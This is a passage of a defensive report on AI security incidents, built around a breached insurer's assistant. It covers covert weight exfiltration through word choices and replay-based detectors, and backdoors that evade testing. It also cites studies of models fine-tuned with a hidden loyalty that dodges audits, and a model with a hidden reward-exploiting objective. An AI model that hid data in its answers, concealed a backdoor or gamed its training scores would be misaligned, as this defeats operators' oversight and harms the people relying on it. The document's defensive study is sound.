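TokenRhythm also recalibrated two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest configurations. Neither detected any 10% substitutions with 200 requests. This result is plausible, because a threshold loose enough to accept every honest configuration will also accept many dishonest ones. But TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites Cai and colleagues, who also found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

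A customer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask the provider what changed, and a contract that obliges the provider to answer may be more useful than a better test. The customer also has to collect baseline answers before anything goes wrong, because after a breach there may be nothing to compare new answers with unless the provider's model is open.

### Detecting stolen weights in outgoing traffic

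Large models take time to steal, which gives the defender a chance to notice. The table shows transfer times at two speeds, assuming that each of the insurer's 50,000 training conversations is 4 kilobytes.

| What the thief copies | At 10 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| A terabyte of weights | 28 hours | 12 days |
| The insurer's 16-gigabyte model | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
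| The insurer's 50,000 conversations | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth around its model weights for this reason. The announcement gave no rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Such limits suit companies with very large models. The insurer would have to set its limit so low that ordinary work might suffer, and even then stealing the conversations would take only minutes.

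A limit also can't block the answers a model sends to its users. An intruder who controls the model's server could hide pieces of the weights in the choice of words, so that each answer reads normally but an accomplice can decode it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a defence against this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

Their defence relies on the fact that software generates a model's random choices from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the prompt, the seed and the weights can work out which token the model should have chosen at each point. The company logs all prompts, answers and seeds, and a separate verification server replays a random selection. A replay can check individual tokens, whereas tests such as Gao's compare overall distributions without using a shared seed, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

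Replays don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and how busy it is. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could happen for about 2% of tokens. A careful thief has to hide the message in those choices, which leaves little room for it.

For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry stolen data undetected. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false positive rate as below 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% later. A rate near 1% would give the security team about a hundred times as much honest traffic to review. The calculation assumes that the intruder can't tamper with the logs or the verification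 server and has no other way to send data out.

Rinberg and colleagues didn't specify how to combine weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a method that works like a bet against the server. It looks for answers with a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the program multiplies it by

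1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair, and a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200. The program raises the alarm at 200. If half of all answers became suspicious, it would get there after about 13.

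The full method makes seven such bets at once, each for a different size of mismatch, and averages them. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even allowing for errors in estimating q and however long the monitoring runs. This holds only while the mix of prompts and the server software stay the same, so an ordinary software update may require recalibration.

In tests on four models, the method caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The researchers also tried using the classification from Rinberg and colleagues as an instant alarm, a use its designers hadn't specified. It went off on every honest stream of answers and on none of the thief's. A thief who knew the seed was harder to catch, and although the new method always detected one on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, it never did so within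 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits.

If the insurer's assistant writes 3 million tokens a day, a thief leaking 0.026 bits per token would need over 4,000 years to extract the 16-gigabyte model. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 10,000 tokens, or 33 answers of 300 tokens each. Replaying answers can therefore make theft of the weights impractical but still miss the theft of a short secret such as a password.

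### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, without stealing the weights. This is called distillation. Each request looks like normal use, so the provider has to check for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, prompts built from the same template, or activity that continues steadily day and night.

Counting requests per account isn't enough to tell whether a model is being stolen. A million prompts spread over 1,000 accounts and 30 days come to about 33 per account per day, which many honest customers exceed. A company that tests its own product may also send thousands of similar prompts. The provider needs other evidence that the accounts are connected, and much of that evidence is private.

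This makes accusations of distillation hard to check. ComplexDiscovery reports that on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, claimed on X that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's model Fable in a covert, industrial-scale operation to develop K3. The best evidence for or against this would be Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data, which outsiders don't have.

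Moonshot published K3's weights, so outsiders can study them, but there is little to compare them with. Cisco has tested whether a model's weights and behaviour can show that it descends from another, using NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen weights. But a distilled model learns its own weights, and Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's. Similar answers from the two models would be some evidence of copying, but K3 could also have picked up Claude's habits from text that other people had posted online. An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could check whether the suspicious accounts existed and what they asked for. Linking the answers those accounts received to K3 would probably still require evidence from Moonshot.

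### What the insurer can establish

Version 6 matches a hash that the insurer signed 50 days ago in a separate system, which the stolen credential couldn't reach, so nobody has replaced or edited the file since then. But the surviving logs begin 20 days after version 6 was trained. If the intruder already had access before training, they could have poisoned the training conversations, and the insurer would have signed the poisoned model.

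Version 7 also has a valid signature, but it came from the compromised registry. Anyone who could write to the registry may have been able to get their own file signed, so the insurer should treat version 7 as unsigned. The servers that answer policyholders may hold better evidence. If one of them kept the copy it loaded when version 7 went into service, the team can compare that copy's hash with the registry's. If the hashes differ, someone needs to explain why. If they match, a later swap is unlikely, but the training conversations could still have been poisoned, because the intruder had write access when training ran. Comparing version 7's answers with version 6's wouldn't show whether version 7 was tampered with, because honest fine-tuning would also change the answers.

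Version 5 remains doubtful unless the separate system recorded its hash too. The publisher's original model is easier to check, since the insurer can download it again and verify the publisher's signature. If the publisher didn't sign the model, the insurer should follow Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice and record its integrity as an open risk.

To look for theft, the team should add up the outbound data sent to each destination over the whole 30 days. Searching for one large transfer could miss a slow theft, because 16 gigabytes can be removed in 30 days at only about 6 kilobytes a second. The thief could also quantise the model to 4 bits per weight first, shrinking it to 4 gigabytes. If the total sent to unfamiliar destinations is well below 4 gigabytes, the model probably didn't leave the network in the past 30 days. The conversations would fit into 200 megabytes, though, so the team has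 to account for much smaller transfers before telling policyholders that their data is safe. The team has no traffic records to check for any theft before the logs begin.

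## Containing the breach and preserving the evidence

The insurer's systems delete logs after 30 days, and the oldest file, which contains the intruder's earliest known login, is due to be deleted tonight. An engineer should therefore switch off log deletion before anyone changes a password or takes the assistant offline.

Containing a breach means keeping it from doing further harm, and the quickest ways to do that often destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and overwriting a suspect file may remove the only copy investigators could examine. Losing evidence matters more with a learned model than with ordinary software, because the model's weights are hard to interpret and investigators depend on the records around them.

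### The first steps, in order

1. Capture what would vanish first. Besides the logs, the team saves the memory of the servers that answer policyholders and sets aside any local copy of version 7, because a restart could overwrite that copy with whatever file is now in the registry.
2. Revoke the stolen credential, along with every session and key that the intruder opened with it. A new password alone may leave an open session working.
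3. Stop all writes to the training store and the model registry, from every account, since the intruder may control more than one.
4. Cancel the fine-tuning run due in 10 days, and any other scheduled job that trains on the same conversations.
5. Isolate version 7, or disable its tools so that it can write text but can't act on other systems.
6. Move the work to an earlier version or to staff.

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment. The insurer would do better to save only the servers' memory before step 2 and copy the stored files after step 3. Those files, three versions of the model and 50,000 conversations, come to about 48 gigabytes. Copying them at 10 megabytes a second takes 80 minutes, during which the intruder could go on altering them. If the intruder is deleting files or moving money, the team should revoke access at once,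 even if that means losing whatever was in memory.

For each copy, the team records a hash, the time and the name of the person who made it, then logs every later transfer. This record, which investigators call a chain of custody, works well for weights and datasets. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a retrieval store changes as staff add and remove documents, so a copy shows its contents at only one moment.

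### Shutting down, limiting or watching

Taking version 7 out of service is the only sure way to stop it giving bad answers, but it is expensive. At 3 million tokens a day and 300 tokens an answer, the assistant gives about 10,000 answers a day. If staff took over all of them at five minutes each, the insurer would need about 100 people. Some of those people may start pasting claims into a public chatbot to keep up. Managers will also want the assistant back quickly, which makes it more likely that someone restores an unchecked version.

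The insurer could instead keep version 7 for general questions and give claim decisions to staff. If one in ten questions concerns a claim decision, about ten people could handle those questions. But the team has to guess which functions are dangerous. A model without tools can still tell a policyholder the wrong deadline for filing a claim, and staff may act on its answers.

A third option is to leave the intruder's access open and watch. Investigators may learn which files the intruder cares about and which other accounts they use, while avoiding alerting someone who might destroy evidence. But they learn nothing until the intruder comes back. The insurer's logs show 12 logins in 30 days. If logins occur at random, the chance of seeing one is about 33% in a day, 70% in three days and 94% in a week. Over three days, version 7 would give another 30,000 answers.

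The team can avoid much of this drawback by redirecting the stolen credential to an isolated copy of the store and registry, while freezing the real ones and taking version 7 out of service. The intruder may notice, and a convincing copy takes time to build. But for a system that advises the public, it is hard to justify watching the intruder without a safeguard like this. Any reporting deadline that has started also keeps running while the team watches.

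Someone needs the authority to make this choice at night. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers advise.

### Containment for different kinds of system

CoSAI lists short-term measures for any AI system, such as emergency prompt filters, limits on the number of requests and blocks on particular users. It also lists measures for each system design, including agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running tools in several steps.

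| System | Measures that CoSAI lists | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Validate inputs, lower the temperature, filter content | A filter can't look for a trigger that nobody knows |
| Model with memory of past conversations | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge histories | Purging destroys the record of what an attacker planted |
| Model with a retrieval store | Quarantine data sources, validate retrieved results | Altered weights stay in service |
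| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, cut each permission to the minimum | People may still act on bad answers |
| Agent with a retrieval store | Combine the above, with attention to the connections between components | More parts to freeze and copy at once |

Most of these measures are suited to attacks through the model's inputs and do much less against altered weights. Lowering the temperature could even make a backdoor more reliable, because the model then picks its most probable word more often, and a successful backdoor makes the attacker's words the most probable once the trigger appears. The useful measures for the insurer are those CoSAI lists elsewhere: copying the weights, disabling tools and going back to a prior model.

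### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, starts with the processor and memory and ends with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent nine-layer order for AI systems. The right-hand column below applies their order to a company that rents its model.

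| Evidence, most volatile first | When it is lost | Who usually holds it if the model is rented |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chips: the model's intermediate calculations | Within or between requests | Provider |
| 2. The full text given to the model, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | At the end of the request, unless someone logs it | Customer, apart from anything the provider adds |
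| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | At once, unless a capture is running | Customer and provider, each for its own part |
| 4. Memory of the host servers | On restart | Customer and provider, each for its own part |
| 5. Logs of requests and answers | When the logging system deletes them, if they exist at all | Customer and provider |
| 6. The retrieval store | As documents change | Customer |
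| 7. Records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory | As the agent continues, if the software keeps them | Customer |
| 8. Checkpoints and weights | Rarely | Provider |
| 9. Training data and the records of how the provider built the model | Rarely | Provider |

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, investigators using current tools usually can't recover the first layer after the event unless someone set up a way to record it beforehand. The second layer is easier to keep because the software that assembles the text can write it to a log.

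The last two layers survive longest and often reveal most about poisoning, but the victim seldom has them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent a case in which a financial firm's rented assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show from its logs that a suspicious document in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. Only the provider can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the assistant behaves badly, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The researchers give the firm's finding medium confidence, the provider's high and the regulator's low. These grades are illustrative rather than measured, but the difference in access is real. Hugging Face's responders also depended on logs from a machine outside their own network.

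A victim can ask the provider for evidence, but no standard procedure obliges the provider to hand it over. The best time to agree on access to evidence is when signing the contract. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to agree in writing with their suppliers on what technical access the suppliers give, according to the amended AI Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers have postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest.

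The insurer is better off than the financial firm because it holds its own fine-tuned weights and conversations, and lacks only the training records of the publisher's original model. The proposed order is based on how fast evidence decays on its own, but an intruder can speed up the decay. This intruder could write to the weights and training data, the two most durable layers. The insurer should therefore protect them on the first day, along with the logs, instead of leaving them until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure a first scaffold that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations.

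### What the team needs to have logged

Much of this evidence exists only if someone arranged to record it before the breach. From CoSAI's list of log fields and the questions that arise in the insurer's case, the necessary records are:

- for each answer, the time, the user or program that asked, a session number, the full text given to the model, its settings, the raw answer, the retrieved documents and any tool calls;
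- for each change to the system prompt, retrieval store or settings, the old and new contents and the account that made the change;
- for each conversation that enters the training store, the model version that took part in it and the training runs that later used it;
- for each copy of a weights file, its hash and its destination.

These take up too little storage to justify leaving them out. At about four bytes a token, the assistant's 3 million daily tokens take up 12 megabytes. If the text it reads is 20 times as long, a year of complete logs comes to about 90 gigabytes. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because the logs contain policyholders' claims and would be worth stealing. CoSAI advises organisations to set retention periods when they design a system and to control access to logged prompts.

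A version name in a log is weak evidence, because someone who replaces the model file can leave the name unchanged. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They say investigators still lack this capability.

For attestation, the server could hash the weights when it loads them and sign a short record with each answer. The record would contain the time, the settings, and hashes of the weights, the answer, the system prompt and the retrieved documents. A customer who kept these records could later show which weights file had produced a harmful answer, even if the provider had since retired that file. As with provenance records, an intruder could forge these attestations if the compromised server held the signing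 key, and a valid one wouldn't show that the model was harmless.

Such records could shorten the insurer's list of people to contact. Suppose they showed that the servers had loaded one file for 14 days and then a different one, also called version 7, for the past six. If the swap turned out to be the only tampering, the insurer would have about 60,000 answers to review instead of 200,000.

### What containment can't bring back

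A company can't cancel stolen weights as it would a stolen password. The thief can run the model on their own machines indefinitely and study it without leaving a trace in the owner's logs. The owner can still change any key that appeared in the system prompt and block the accounts that the model used. It should also consider that the theft of a model fine-tuned on policyholders' conversations may expose some of those conversations. CoSAI lists model inversion among its incidents, in which someone extracts private training data from a model's responses.

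A tampered model may have spread even if nobody stole it. Engineers may have compressed it or trained it further, customers may hold copies, and its answers may have become training data. The team can trace this spread by starting a list with the tampered model, then adding any copies of its file, models built from it, and places its answers went. It then repeats the search for each new entry until no more appear.

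Suppose every fine-tuning run starts from the publisher's original weights, the assistant also searches a store of help articles, and version 7 entered service on the day the insurer trained it. The list might look like this.

| Descendant of version 7 | Where the record is | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy on 40 laptops used by claims inspectors | Software distribution log | Disable it on every laptop |
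| A model for sorting complaints, which another department trained from version 7 | Training job's settings | Stop using it and keep the file |
| A copy sent to a partner company | File transfer log and contract | Tell the partner, and ask it to save its logs before it stops using the copy |
| 12,000 conversations that staff have reviewed for version 8 | Version number in the conversation log | Set them aside |
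| 300 help articles that staff wrote with version 7 | Document history | Remove them from search |
| 200,000 answers to policyholders and staff | Answer log | Keep them for review |

The second round of questions adds less obvious entries. The complaints model has sorted letters for two weeks, and its labels may have entered another dataset. Every version of the assistant searches the help articles, so if the insurer went back to version 6 but left the articles in place, version 6 would repeat text from version 7.

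Version 8's training starts from the publisher's model, so it wouldn't inherit version 7's weights, but it could learn from version 7's answers in the 12,000 conversations. Training on answers that someone produced with the trigger would be clearly dangerous. Ordinary-looking answers might also pass on a backdoor, though this is less certain, so the team should set aside all 12,000 conversations, not only the suspicious ones.

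This list covers the damage if someone altered version 7's file. If the team later finds that someone poisoned the training conversations, it needs another list that starts from those conversations, because versions 5 and 6 may have learned from them too. The list will also miss any copy nobody recorded. A company that has published its weights can announce the hash of the bad version but can't make strangers delete their copies.

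### Reporting before the cause is known

Data breach laws generally apply when an intruder obtains personal data. Gold (2026) points out in *A new day has dawned* that poisoning a model or stealing its weights may therefore trigger no duty to notify anyone, even if the model later harms people. A few newer rules concern the model itself.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Does it apply yet? |
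|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably not before December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories that provide the most advanced models | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
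| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Access to, alteration of or theft of weights that results in death or injury, and certain other catastrophic harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's definition since its amendment in 2026 | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

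It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 takes effect. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the postponed duties in chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in chapter IX, so on a literal reading the reporting duty may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so there is probably nothing to report under it yet. In 2025, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the Commission's guidance on Article 73 to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists that guidance as a draft.

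The National Law Review notes that the delay did not cover duties on general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced ones already have to report serious incidents, and the code gives them a way to comply. The code's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under this part, according to the statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code's definition of weight exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so a signatory could have to report a theft within five days even if nobody has been harmed.

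In California, the same theft would not be reportable on those grounds unless someone died or was hurt. That requirement excludes most of what a security team would call a breach of a model, including a backdoor that someone finds before it does any damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the normal reporting deadline as 15 days from discovery, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives 24 hours for imminent threats.

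To meet these deadlines, a company can file a first report before it finishes its investigation. The investigation may take weeks, particularly since, as Gold notes, an intruder may have poisoned the data weeks or months before the model misbehaves. Under the code, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events and the response. The root-cause analysis can follow in updates at least every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The California law, according to Counsel Stack's copy, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and an indication of whether the company's internal use of the model was involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the first report can be incomplete.

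Deciding whether an incident is reportable at all is harder, because the answer can depend on the cause. If a driver dies after following bad advice from a model with altered weights, California's definition applies only if the alteration led to the death, which the developer may be unable to establish within 15 days. Article 73 handles this better because it requires a report when a causal link is reasonably likely. A company that waits for proof risks missing the deadline, but reporting every suspicion risks public alarm and litigation, according to Gold.

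Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the only copy of a suspect model to see whether the fault disappears would probably count as such an investigation. Running the experiment on a duplicate avoids the problem, which is another reason to copy the weights early.

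None of these four rules is likely to cover the insurer. Its model is far smaller than the frontier models that the code and the American laws address. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but the assistant only answers questions and helps with claims. If the insurer operates in the EU, however, data protection law may cover the training conversations. That law treats unauthorised access to personal data, or unauthorised alteration of it, as a breach, and normally requires the insurer to notify the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely. Gold's warning about a gap in the law is therefore right for theft or alteration of the model itself, but poisoning a store of real conversations can fall under the older rules. CoSAI adds that EU financial institutions have their own reporting rules under another law, DORA.

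After 72 hours, the insurer can report that someone with a stolen credential was able to read and change the conversations for at least 30 days. It should add that its logs go back no further, and that it doesn't yet know whether anyone poisoned the conversations.

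## Why a learned model does not show how it was compromised

Three days after discovering the stolen credential, the insurer can tell the regulator how someone got in but not whether they altered the assistant. The team has copied all three versions of the model and all 50,000 conversations, but nobody can read a model's weights as a record of what happened to it.

An investigation has to establish how the intruder got in, what they changed and what the model will do now. Ordinary forensics usually shows how the intruder got in, and trusted hashes can show which files changed. But when a changed file contains weights, a hash mismatch does not show how the change affects the model's answers.

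A registry can log that an account overwrote version 7 of a model at 2 a.m., but investigators still have to work out what the new file does. Gold therefore goes slightly too far in writing that a compromised model produces no clean log entry showing the tampering, only shifts in its outputs that may be hard to tell from normal drift. When Baggili and Behzadan proposed the investigation of AI failures as a discipline of its own in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019), they listed the difficulty of working out what a model does among the main obstacles. They argued that a sound root-cause analysis may require an accurate account of how the model reached its decision, and that research was far from providing one.

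### An altered program and an altered model

Suppose an ordinary program rejects any insurance claim that arrives more than 60 days after an accident, and an intruder changes the 60 to 30. A tool that compares the altered program with the original prints the one line that differs. A programmer who reads that line can tell which claims the change affects without running the program, and can fix it by changing the 30 back to 60.

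Software can do some of this reading too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) described static analysis, in which a tool uses source code to map the paths a program can take, then searches the map for forbidden patterns. They noted that researchers had explored the equivalent for models much less. They also left open whether investigators should examine the model file, the queries, the training data or something else after an attack on a model.

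Now suppose the intruder alters the assistant's weights so that it tells policyholders the deadline is 30 days. No line in the file contains the deadline. A comparison tool would print pairs of numbers, such as 0.0131 before and 0.0127 after, for as many as 8 billion weights. Reading 8 billion pairs at one a second would take about 250 years, and the reader still couldn't say what deadline the assistant would give.

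### Why nobody can read the change in the weights

No weight has a meaning on its own. Suppose a model has two weights and multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. A model that multiplies by 1 and then by 6 gives the same answer to every input, although both weights differ. Changing only the 3 to a 4, however, alters the answer to every input except zero. How much two weights files differ is therefore a poor measure of how differently the models behave. In a language model, each answer draws on a great many weights, and each weight contributes to answers on many unrelated subjects, so there is usually no small group of weights that holds only a single fact, such as the claims deadline.

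Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights. Each of the insurer's training runs can change nearly all 8 billion weights slightly, whereas the experimental backdoor from Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed only about one weight in 5,000. If the backdoor's changes were about the usual size, they would not stand out. The insurer could treat any difference from a trusted copy of version 7 as suspicious, but it doesn't have one.

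Training also keeps no record of which example taught the model what. Suppose the program trains on 50 conversations at a time. At each step, it adjusts every weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₅₀) / 50

Here g₁ measures how fast the model's error on the first conversation would grow if the weight rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program keeps the new weight and discards the rest. One pass through 50,000 conversations takes 1,000 steps, and the finished weight is the starting value plus all the adjustments. A total of 12 can come from 5 and 7, or from 20 and −8, and nobody can tell which from the total alone. The insurer could have saved the weights after every step, using 16 terabytes per run, and recomputed each conversation's contribution from the copies. Without the copies, it has to rely on data attribution, which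 estimates those contributions afterwards.

Even an obvious fault could have any of several causes, as when a policyholder complains that the assistant gave a 30-day deadline instead of 60.

| Possible cause | What changed | Can an investigator read the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training conversations | The training store, and then the weights | Yes in the store, if the conversations are still there, but not in the weights |
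| Edited weights | The weights file | No, though a trusted hash would reveal that the file changed |
| A false help article | The retrieval store | Yes |
| An instruction hidden in a message or attachment | The text given to the model | Yes, if the insurer logged it |
| An honest error | Nothing | There is no change to read |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the last possibility in their list of causes so that investigators don't assume an attacker caused every harmful answer.

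Asking the same question again may not narrow down the cause, because the model picks its words partly at random. If an assistant gives a wrong deadline one time in five, it will give the right one in all five repeats about a third of the time. The retrieved documents or the server software may also have changed since the incident.

### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

If nobody can read the weights, testers can still send the model many prompts and look for bad answers. This works well for faults that appear often, but finding a backdoor requires a prompt that includes the trigger, and the number of possible triggers grows very quickly with their length. The table assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a team that can test 1,000 prompts a second.

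| Length of the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| Three tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 4,000 years |

Backdoor scanners search more efficiently than this, and there are fewer candidates to try if the attacker chose a readable phrase. But a trigger can be longer than three tokens, work only in certain kinds of question, or be a date or a writing style.

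The team could instead test a random sample. If the model fails on a share p of some kind of input, the chance that n random tests of that kind all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A team that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At the insurer's 10,000 answers a day, that still allows up to ten bad answers daily.

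More seriously, the bound covers only inputs like those in the test. If the team took its 3,000 questions from policyholders' messages, it has learned how the assistant treats policyholders, but an attacker who types the trigger may still get the hidden behaviour every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that hires a contractor to train its loan model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, but will probably miss bad decisions on rare applications.

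In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a behaviour without a fixed trigger phrase. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. On ordinary chat, their next-word probabilities were almost the same as before fine-tuning.

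The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques, such as questioning the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it. Testing without knowing the politician's name found nothing in more than 3,000 attempts on seven models, including one that misbehaved in 70% of the relevant conversations. This was true even when the prompts drew on knowledge of what set the behaviour off. With the name, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. The researchers wrote only ten prompts for each technique at each level of knowledge, so testers with more varied prompts might have done better.

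### What cryptography proves about hidden backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

One theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers a customer who can only send inputs and see answers. Whatever the training method, a dishonest trainer can give this customer a backdoored classifier that behaves like the honestly trained one, and nobody without the backdoor key can feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures also depend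 on them.

Another of their theorems covers a customer who has the weights, the design of the network and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network known as random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

Here x is the input, and the sign of the sum, plus or minus, is the classifier's answer. The trainer picks the g's and b's at random at the start, and training adjusts only the w's. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed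 power of the network's size, can tell the doctored network from one trained honestly.

The theorem rules out any efficient inspection method that could clear every possible model of backdoors. It does not show that backdoors in the models people use today are undetectable. The network in the proof has one hidden layer with random weights that never change, whereas training a language model adjusts many layers over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive further training. Their other backdoor, designed to go unnoticed by customers who see only the model's answers, can survive it, but they did not try to hide that one from someone who examines the network itself.

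The dishonest trainer in the theorem also controls the training from the start. A customer could guard against this particular backdoor by supplying the random numbers used in training or demanding proof that the trainer generated them honestly. Evidence about the training can therefore expose a fraud that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can train a detector for backdoors that come from poisoned data. Suppose an attacker inserts a backdoor using only the labels on 1,000 training examples, some with the trigger and some without. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure must have learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender who has as many such examples can run the same procedure and get a detector that is about as accurate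 as the backdoor. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. With a key designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at the level of guessing.

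But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and the insurer has none. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, which an attacker can make harder by using rare triggers. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as the insurer's intruder could have done. It shows that data poisoning cannot hide a trigger as securely as an encryption key, but it gives the insurer no way to start looking for one.

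### How much access helps an investigator

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case of the misbehaving financial assistant, the provider has white-box access. It can link the behaviour to training examples, compare the weights with a known good version and examine the model's internal calculations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the results as indicators rather than automatic proof, because on large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

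The firm that deployed the assistant has grey-box access. It can compare its logs to show which documents the assistant retrieved and that the transaction checks ran as configured. This makes a skipped check an unlikely cause, but the firm can't look inside the model to test other explanations. The regulator starts with only the assistant's outputs, though it can train a substitute that imitates the assistant and study that instead. A cause that explains the substitute's behaviour may not explain the original's, and investigators have no agreed way to express how uncertain such a finding is.

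Researchers have tested how much access helps by staging auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, whose model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scores used to train it. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that the teams had different levels of access, and that tools for examining the model's internal calculations could recover the objective, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

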